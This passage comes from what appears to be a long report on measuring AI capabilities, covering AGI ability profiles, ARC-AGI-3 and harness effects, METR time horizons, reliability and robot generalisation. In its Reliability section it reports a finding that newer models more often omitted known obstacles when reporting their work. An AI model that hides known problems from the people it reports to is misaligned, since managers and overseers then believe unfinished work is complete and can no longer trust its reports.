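The larger problem is that the result depends heavily on small decisions. It would have been different if a grader had given GPT-5 one point out of ten for memory storage instead of none, or if the list had treated long-term memory as one ability instead of two. The second change is plausible. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped write *A Definition of AGI*, had earlier combined the models behind CHC theory into a list of 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*,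 that list has a single entry for long-term storage and retrieval.

| GPT-5's total | Published points | One point for memory storage | One long-term memory ability, nine in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 58% | 61% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Coherence-based measure | 22% | 48% | 54% |

Either change more than doubles the coherence-based score but barely affects the arithmetic mean. Fourati is right that the arithmetic mean can hide a missing ability. But his measure greatly exaggerates the difference between lacking an ability and barely having it, and human graders decide which of the two is true of a system.

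Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and that these results are closer to the measure's 24% for GPT-5 than to 57%. This is weak evidence, because a score on a puzzle test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles, and there is no reason it should equal a percentage of human ability. Fourati also accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

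### Google DeepMind's protocol

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues published Google DeepMind's list of human mental abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026). They criticise earlier attempts, including *A Definition of AGI*, for not covering all of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with people.

Their list draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including brain imaging and studies of patients, as well as correlations between test scores. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting an impulse). Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Learning and social ability each have their own entry, whereas *A Definition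 of AGI* spreads social ability across several categories.

The protocol has three steps. First, researchers test a system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no developer can have trained a system on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, researchers calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, and how uncertain each figure is.

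This would be a much better comparison with people than a grader's points. But Burnell and colleagues' proposed reading of the profiles is too strict in describing a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty as having significant cognitive weaknesses. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the real share would be higher, but it could never be more than half. Most people would therefore have "significant cognitive weaknesses" too, so how far a system falls below the median matters more than whether it does.

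The paper gives no results for real systems. Its three profiles are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues say that several faculties still lack good tests. Google DeepMind therefore ran a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), by one of the entrants, describes the task as designing tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and @IT's *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか？* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, gives 1 June as the planned date for the results. Winning entries would supply tests for the first step, but drawing a real profile would still require the comparison with a representative sample of adults.

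### The OECD's scales

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, designed its indicators for policymakers who want to know how AI might affect work and education. It published a beta version in 2025, after five years of work with more than 50 experts. The nine scales cover language; vision; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; handling objects; and robotic intelligence.

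Each scale has five levels leading up to full human equivalence. Each level has a short description of what systems can do accurately and consistently at that level, and experts assign a level by comparing the evidence with these descriptions. The 2025 edition puts current systems at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

This isn't comparable to GPT-5's 57%, even though it looks similar. The levels are in order of difficulty, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, so level 3 doesn't mean 60% of the way to human ability. The scales are also stricter than a test that a system can pass with one good answer, because they require consistency.

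The narrow range of levels doesn't prove that AI's abilities are even, because two abilities can differ a lot and still get the same level on a five-step scale. Expert ratings can draw on many kinds of evidence, including robot trials, which a written test can't replace. But the ratings go out of date, and the OECD planned a system of regular updates for the first full version.

### Whether human tests suit machines

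A test of mental ability is useful for people because their scores predict how they will do at other things. The evidence for this comes from people, so a machine's score may mean something different. This is a bit like using a medical model in a hospital it wasn't trained on, where its scores may also mean something different.

Melanie Mitchell, a researcher who studies AI and human thinking, points out in *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review that exams such as the bar exam for lawyers are designed for people who haven't memorised large parts of the internet. A person who answers a hard legal question has probably also learnt to apply the law, but a language model may instead have been trained on a very similar question. Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

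CHC theory also can't reveal an ability that all healthy adults share, because it is based on differences between people. Hardly any adult needs a test of object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. But it was among the weakest of the eight abilities that *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) estimated for each AI system. Intelligence tests for adults would be a poor way to find such a gap, because their designers had no reason to look for it.

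The same study also found action planning among the weakest abilities, although GPT-5 had received the full point for planning in *A Definition of AGI*. GPT-5 earned that point on written puzzles, such as arranging a 14-day trip through three cities with limited flights. The results don't contradict each other, because the two planning tests measured different things and the studies used different systems and scoring methods. But a high score on one planning test doesn't show that a system can plan well in general.

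*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a score can describe how a system did on a particular set of questions without further evidence, but that researchers who use it to predict what the system will do elsewhere have to check it against new tasks of the relevant kind. In one study the paper cites, ranking language models by their scores on human psychological tests failed to reproduce their ranking by actual behaviour, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Those are attitudes, so tests of ability may well predict behaviour better, but researchers would have to show this.

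Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by asking graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones, which would expose a system that has memorised the answers. They also treat success on an existing set of questions as necessary but not sufficient for earning a point. Burnell and colleagues go further with private tasks in many formats. They expect that some parts of human cognition won't matter for machines and that machines will have abilities people lack, so their list covers what a system can do and leaves open how it does it.

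These precautions deal with memorised answers and odd question formats, but they don't show that the scores predict performance at real work. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that this still needs research, and they insist that a good profile doesn't replace testing a system on the job it will do.

### Jagged ability

"Jagged" can describe two patterns. GPT-5's profile is uneven across abilities, scoring 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage. Mitchell is mainly concerned with unevenness within a single ability. People who can solve one problem can usually solve another of the same kind, but an AI system may solve the first and fail at a second that people would consider almost identical.

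Her example comes from researchers at Apple. A boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small, and the model must say how many he has. The answer is 190, because size is irrelevant. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when such details were added to problems. Altered medical exam questions caused similar drops in scores. A profile of ten scores can't show this kind of failure, because a model that solves all the standard problems gets full marks for mathematics.

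In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of this second kind of unevenness. Kelly (2026) introduced it in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* as a set of 544 prompts that measures how reliable language models are. Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the prompts are simple, everyday questions, which a model has to answer correctly every time it is asked. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, if each attempt is independent. The company also offered $50,000 in prizes to people who could find tasks that the best models still fail.

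Evidence is mixed on whether AI systems are becoming more uneven across abilities. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, which is the main justification for a single measure of intelligence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* reports that Krakauer (2026) used four benchmarks to examine whether the same is true of AI models. One underlying score accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. A second factor went from about one-fifteenth as important as the first to more than half as important. A single number therefore describes the newer models less well, at least on those four benchmarks.

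*GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks each require several abilities at once, had a different result in May 2026. Models that were strong overall were strong in most of its seven categories, and GPT 5.4 Pro performed fairly evenly across the four hardest. The test's design may explain part of this, since a model can use one ability to make up for a weakness in another. The results also compare models with each other, not with people, so if all the models share a weakness that people don't have, their abilities can look even when they are uneven by human standards.

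The August 2026 study fits this explanation. Its two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates, and models with higher overall estimates tended to be better at every ability. But the order of abilities was much the same for every system, with factual memory, language and social cognition at the top and planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence at the bottom.

### Tools that stand in for an ability

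A system with no lasting memory can still answer questions about last week's conversations if its software stores them and adds them to the prompt. One that makes up facts can look them up on the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long prompts are an inefficient substitute for memory and stop working when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Search has a similar limit, because looking up a document is different from having learnt from experience.

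Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't reveal how their systems work inside, and people won't be using a model stripped of its tools. They admit this causes problems. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. The same model also becomes more "intelligent" when someone writes better software around it. Their remedy is to give the human participants the same tools.

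Whether to test an AI system with or without its tools depends on the question. An employer who needs correct answers has little reason to care whether they come from memory or a search, and people use notebooks and calculators too. A researcher has to test the system without the tool to find out whether it will cope when the tool fails or when the relevant experience isn't in any document. Testing the system with its tools is the fairer way to find out how much of human behaviour AI can match, provided the tasks are long enough to expose workarounds that eventually fail.

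### What the lists leave out

Every list of abilities involves choices about what matters, since leaving an ability out has the same effect as giving it no weight. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each ability the same weight to reward breadth, and they say that other weights could be reasonable. Changing the weights alone could move GPT-5's total anywhere between 0%, its score for memory storage, and 100%, its score for mathematics.

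*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also uses CHC theory but selects different abilities. Its measure of generality covers quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, plus a separately scored category for the senses and movement. It assesses memory and speed in another part of the evaluation. GPT-5 averages 78% on the closest matches to the four kinds of reasoning (mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, and reading and writing), against 57% on the full list. However, a chatbot without a body would presumably do very badly on movement.

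McGrew's 16 abilities include smell, touch, awareness of one's own movements and motor skill. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped these because they wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This distinction is hard to apply consistently, though it is reasonable for something like muscle strength. Their list gives a point for moving a computer mouse quickly and accurately, which is a motor skill in people. Much of the difficulty of threading a needle is also mental, since the brain has to judge distances and correct the hand as it moves.

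Burnell and colleagues include the control of a body or robot under generation, but their first version doesn't cover touch, smell or temperature in detail. They think it is unclear how important these senses are for intelligent behaviour, although they note that the senses could be very useful in a system for cooking or manufacturing. The OECD gives bodily skill the most coverage, with two of its nine scales.

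Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested how much the choice of definition affects the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under the definition based on CHC theory or one based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Definitions based on economic value gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, so another researcher might classify some of them differently. But people who agree on what a system can do may still disagree about whether it matches human intelligence, because outperforming people on many tasks is a different standard from matching the full range of their abilities.

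## Long tasks, unfamiliar environments and learning on the job

Most tests of mental ability take minutes and come with instructions. But a new employee may spend weeks on one project, has to work out what the boss really wants, and should be better at the job after six months than on the first day.

In October 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) listed six weaknesses that still kept AI systems from doing most mental work: difficulty with tasks whose results are hard to check, tasks that take people a long time and messy real-world settings, and limited reliability, adaptability and original insight. The list, in *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, draws on interviews with experts, a literature review and an internal workshop. The findings apply to systems as of September 2025, according to the full study, *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen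 and colleagues.

AISI mostly interviewed experts who think larger versions of today's language models will be enough to automate most mental work. Experts who doubt this might have named deeper problems, but since their list of weaknesses comes largely from optimists, it probably didn't exaggerate the weaknesses of AI in 2025. Some of those weaknesses shrank a great deal over the following year.

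### Games without instructions

AISI's experts described adaptability as learning on the job. The first step is to make sense of a situation that nobody has explained. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in AI reasoning, built a test of this step. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small computer games, which it calls environments, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell.

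The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the keys do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The game waits for each move, so fast reflexes don't help. It contains no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and requires only a basic grasp of objects, shapes, simple physics and things that move with a purpose. The first level is easy and introduces the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learnt.

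Of the games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different from the public ones, so a system that has practised on the public games still faces a distribution shift.

The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games. It tested each candidate game on ten members of the public and considered the game only if at least two completed every level on their first attempt. The 100% therefore means that some people can solve each game, but a typical person may fail at many of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

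The score measures how few moves a system needs:

score for a level = (moves by a typical successful person / moves by the AI)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of moves among people who completed the level. A system that needs twice as many moves gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the human figure earns a small bonus, but a game's total can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth one-fifteenth of the points and the last a third. A system would score about 63% if it completed every level with 26% more moves than the human figure, or if it matched the human figure on levels worth 63% of the points and failed the rest.

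Scores on the hidden games rose quickly in 2026. These are results from the foundation's standard set-up.

| Model | Month | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% |

A system would score 0.50% by completing only the first of five levels, at human speed, in one game out of thirteen. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two other models. The July record comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which tested that model only at its second-highest reasoning effort because time was short.

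### What a harness adds

A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

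| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns use the same model and games, so the gap comes from how the harness handles memory. Astra did much better when it had its earlier thoughts but no extra reasoning than when it had maximum reasoning but only its notes.

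OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. If each cell of the grid takes one character, that is room for about 42 screens, and a person needs about 50 moves to finish one level of a public game.

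With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is a very large rise for two months. Many people compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which overstates the progress because, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, those two scores came from different harnesses.

The gap also doesn't mean that the Provider Adapter told Astra how to play. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, rejects harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge about it, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. In the foundation's own experiments, a harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, where much of the skill had come from the researchers, but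 left it at 0% on another.

The Provider Adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with people, because human players remember their earlier thinking and would also do worse if they forgot it after every move and had only their notes. The standard harness tests whether a system can identify what is worth writing down, which an agent needs to do on any job too long to fit in its memory. Astra lost more than a third of the available points with the standard harness.

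*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the Provider Adapter. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learnt to finish the games. People were still much cheaper, as Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

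These results are strong evidence that AI systems can do more than repeat what they saw in training. In the 2025 ability profile, GPT-5 did not earn the point for noticing when a hidden rule changes. Within a year, a successor was working out whole games from scratch.

This evidence is limited in two ways. First, as ARC Prize itself stresses, the games are small, always respond to a move in the same way and have a definite end, none of which is true of a hospital ward. Second, it is hard to be sure how unfamiliar the games were. ARC Prize believes that developers' training data covered its two earlier sets of puzzles densely, whether or not the developers intended this. One Gemini 3 model used the puzzles' code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had mentioned either. Companies could in principle also generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. Keeping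 some games hidden partly guards against this. In ARC Prize's 2026 competition, one leading entrant found that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the hidden ones.

The winner of that competition, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with a system that anyone can run offline. Tufa Labs had also won a 2025 preview contest, which used different games, with 12.58%. But competitors can design a system specifically for the competition's games, so the 72.56% is weaker evidence of general adaptability than Astra's score.

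People and models with equal scores may still learn in different ways. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collects reports from people who think aloud as they play, so that researchers can compare how people and models form theories about a game and correct their mistakes.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. It times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives AI systems the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. The system may finish much sooner than a person, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for ten hours.

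The standard calculation assumes that the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount, β, each time the task doubles in length:

log-odds(success) = β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% horizon. Suppose that h is ten hours and β is 0.6. When t is two hours, the log-odds of success are 0.6 × log₂(10/2), or about 1.39, which is a success rate of 80%. The 80% horizon is therefore a fifth of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about three minutes. An employer who can check the work and try again may be happy with a 50% success rate, but one who can't check it needs to go by the 80% or 99% horizon.

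In 2025, AISI put the time horizon's doubling time at about seven months and expected systems to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by 2030. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives four months. A hundredfold increase takes almost four years at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one.

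Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how METR estimates human times. METR averages successful attempts and treats the result as exact, even if few people tried the task. For tasks that nobody completed, it uses a rough estimate. Allowing for these problems changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could be about four hours or 23 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because tasks are harder for people than the successful attempts imply.

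Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the straight line in the formula. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he estimated how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, without assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When horizons double rapidly, part of the reason may be that models are crossing the range where difficulty hardly rises.

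The 50% point is also harder to locate for the newest models. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, its 50% point lies beyond them, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The remedy is to add longer tasks, but those are expensive to try out on people. METR added some in November 2026 but had to estimate how long they would take humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes the update.

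### Work that is hard to check

A person can check a program by running it, but it may take years to learn whether a company chose the right strategy, and people may never agree on whether an essay is good. Tasks that are hard to check are harder to use for both testing and training. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and is much easier when a computer can check millions of answers automatically. AISI therefore expected slower progress on tasks where automatic checking isn't possible.

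METR's November update supports that expectation. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Judging such work is partly a matter of taste, but a different panel would probably have reached a similar result, given that not one design passed. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

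Even ordinary office work can differ from benchmark tasks more than it seems to. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI imply far shorter horizons than METR's tasks do. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon, at 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He attributes this to benchmark designers choosing tasks with clear-cut results, while real work is messier.

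That explanation is plausible, and it resembles the gap between stored X-rays and a working hospital. But the internal data have their own selection problem, because staff decide which tasks to hand over and probably hand over harder ones as models improve. The measured horizon could then grow slowly even if ability grew fast.

Some researchers have put AI systems in charge of real activities to see how they cope with messy settings. In Project Vend, Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine business, which did not make a profit. In AI Village, teams of agents received open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. AISI reports that such trials tended to reveal surprising weaknesses. Both trials predate the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3, so they are better evidence about 2025 than about the end of 2026.

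Later results come mostly from simulated professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes OpenAI's figures for several such tests. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 multi-step assignments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, at less than a third of the cost. It also scored 5.5 points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though Fable's score covered only 113 of the tasks. The assignments are much closer to a job than exam questions are, but each still comes with a brief and the files the model needs. The comparison also includes no human score, and the test gives partial credit, so a half-finished valuation may earn points even though it would be useless to a client.

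### Reliability

Even a small error rate can make a long task likely to fail. If a job has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and nobody corrects the errors, the whole job succeeds only 37% of the time. A system can succeed more often by noticing and fixing its own mistakes, as people do, so reliability depends on self-correction as well as accuracy.

AA-AnalystAgent, one of the tests in OpenAI's November announcement, measures how consistently a model finds the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts. Its average accuracy isn't given, but it must lie between 62.5%, if the model always failed on the other questions, and 92.5%, if it failed on each of them just once. Near the top of that range, the model would score about 90% on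 a typical run, but its answers to more than a third of the questions would sometimes be wrong.

Such errors matter less if the system reports them. AISI's experts worried that models often sound confident when they are wrong. Honesty has also recently got worse on one measure. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. A manager who reads only the final report may believe a task is complete when it isn't. Employees can also leave out problems, but they usually risk their reputation by doing so.

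### Original research

In 2025, most of AISI's experts considered AI systems' failure to produce original scientific insights a major shortcoming. Agents that wrote research papers mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones.

That description no longer fits mathematics. By July 2026, OpenAI had said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem. It asks whether every network that stays connected when you cut any one link has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. In November, Zvi mentioned a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, that someone had obtained with Claude. He had not yet examined the proof, and mathematicians would need to check it carefully.

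The claimed proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but they don't have to follow the whole argument. Mathematical work can therefore be highly original and still easy to check, so a model can try thousands of approaches and needs only one to succeed.

Designing a good test of AI systems also takes originality, but no computer can confirm that a design is good, and METR's staff found nothing they could use in this area. A lack of reliable checks, rather than a lack of new ideas, would explain both results if it were the main obstacle. But the difference could also arise because mathematicians have written down far more of their reasoning for models to learn from than designers of AI tests have.

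AI systems can speed up research as a whole before they do it alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's November 2026 findings from an 11-week study of AI research inside Anthropic. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but human researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as research assistants.

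Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the measured speed-up of 1.9 times. The two figures differ partly because the first is for the newest model and the second covers a whole year. People may also overestimate how much a tool helps them, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

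### What notes can replace

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a system has been put to use. Some of AISI's experts thought that AI could not automate most mental work without it. A standard language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learnt in training, stay fixed while people use it. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage in the 2025 profile of abilities.

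The context window, which is all the text and images a model can process at once, can make up for some of this. If a ward has its own abbreviations, staff can paste in a list of them. Software that stores past conversations can also keep a model's notes on its own mistakes. For facts, instructions and preferences, these methods may work as well as human learning.

In the comparison of ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, Astra learnt the rules, carried them from level to level and needed fewer moves than people. Nothing in the comparison suggests that its weights changed during a game. When it had to rely on its own notes, it lost a lot of what it had learnt. Condensing the conversation works better but still loses detail, and OpenAI notes that a nearly full context window can slightly impair a model's performance.

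Changing a model's weights could preserve knowledge that is hard to write down in notes. A radiologist who has read thousands of images from an old machine knows what a normal one looks like, though she might struggle to explain how she knows. A model could keep some example images in its context window, but not thousands, and it would have to process them again for every patient. Further training could build the same experience into the weights, so the model wouldn't need to process the examples each time.

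Learning on the job also raises the same problems as updating hospital models, such as forgetting earlier skills and learning from the effects of the model's own advice. If every copy of a model learns from its own workplace, the copies become different from one another, and the results of the developer's pre-release tests no longer apply exactly to any of them.

The clearest experiments with changing weights come from the earlier ARC puzzles, in which a system sees a few examples of a hidden rule and applies it to a new grid. In test-time training, a model trains briefly on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. The best system of 2024 on the first set of puzzles used this method and scored 53.5%, compared with about 20% for the winner in 2020. On the harder second set, NVIDIA's team used it with a very small model and won in 2025 with 24%. In 2026, four teams passed 85% and the winner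 reached 91.25%. Faisal credits the progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test.

So a model can learn something useful by changing its weights on a handful of examples. But Claude Opus 5, an ordinary commercial model that reasons at length, scored 90.4% on a different group of hidden puzzles from the second set. For short puzzles, reasoning in the context window seems to work about as well as changing the weights.

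Neither result is continual learning, which has to last beyond the puzzle. AISI suggests watching methods that let a model update its own weights with new knowledge, especially if they move from the laboratory into real use. ARC-AGI-3 could test for lasting improvement with a small change. Its human testers tried about nine games in a session and could apply general lessons from one to the next. In the standard harness, however, a model's notes last for only one game. If a system played all the hidden games in a row and kept what it learnt, researchers could see whether it played the fiftieth better than the first.

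## Robots in homes and workplaces they have not seen

An AI system can play a grid game or write a report without a body. Cooks, nurses and cleaners also need their hands.

A robot in a new home has much the same problem as a medical model in a new hospital. The drawers have different handles, the light comes from another direction, and the cups have shapes it has never gripped. The robot's own mistakes also add to the shift, whereas a medical model's wrong diagnosis doesn't change the next patient's X-ray. A robot that knocks over a cup, for example, has to deal with a spill that may be unlike anything in its training data.

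### From camera images to movements

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models. To build one, developers start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the company Physical Intelligence built to control two-armed robots on wheeled bases.

The model works in two steps. If o stands for the current camera images and joint positions, l for the instruction, s for a short subtask and a for the next movements, then:

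P(a, s | o, l) = P(s | o, l) · P(a | o, s)

Given the instruction "clean the bedroom", the model writes a subtask such as "pick up the pillow". A smaller network then computes the movements for that subtask. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a short series of targets for the arms, grippers and wheels. The robot receives a new target 50 times a second. The model then processes new images and plans the next series.

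The model learns these movements by imitation. A person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and the movements. Training adjusts the model so that, given the same images and instruction, it assigns a high probability to the movements the person chose.

Recordings of robot movements are scarce. Developers can collect text from the web that people wrote for other reasons, but hardly anyone records the joint positions of a robot arm except to train robots. Each hour of recording also takes up a robot and an hour of somebody's time. Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes, which made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from sources such as other kinds of robot and captioned pictures from the web.

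### More homes in the training data

To find out how much the number of homes matters, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They tested each version in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed.

Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a comparison model trained on recordings from the test rooms. Every version was trained on the same number of examples, so the gain came from the variety of locations, not the amount of data. The comparison of pneumonia models trained on data from one hospital and from two could not separate these effects.

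A model trained only on recordings from the 104 locations did significantly worse than one that also had data from other sources. So did a model trained only on recordings from the test rooms. Data from other robots helped with all kinds of tasks. Web data made no significant difference to the household chores, but it helped when an instruction named a kind of object that was missing from the robot recordings.

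The team also tested the full model in three real homes and reported that it succeeded consistently. Scores were averaged over ten trials per task and gave partial credit, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%. A good average therefore doesn't show how often the robot finished the job. The robot had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles. Its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

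### New objects, tasks and robots

A robot may recognise a cup in new lighting but fail to grip one with an unusual handle. Google DeepMind's tests therefore separate changes in how a scene looks from changes in the movements it requires. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) tested changes in appearance by altering the lighting and background or adding distracting objects, and changes in movement by repositioning objects or replacing them with ones of a different shape. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) added 12 entirely new tasks.

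*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer model from Physical Intelligence often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data. It succeeded 60–80% of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them. It could also follow sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had not seen, much better than earlier versions could.

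Variety in the robot data also improved performance on new tasks. Removing the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks hurt that performance much more than removing a random 20%.

In some of the tests, the researchers checked whether models relied on shortcuts. In the training data, rubbish always went into the bin and dishes into a tub, so a model could do well without using the instruction. When the researchers asked for the opposite, the new model did so far more often than its predecessors.

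The company ran these tests itself and can't be sure which tasks were new. Ai and colleagues point out that such a large dataset may contain related skills that nobody collected on purpose. Some of the "unseen" tasks, on which the model's success rate was 60–80%, may therefore have been partly covered by the dataset.

### Trials by outside groups

In autumn 2026, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on real robots at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Five were vision-language-action models, including π0.5. The other three were general-purpose models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) that controlled the robots through a software interface.

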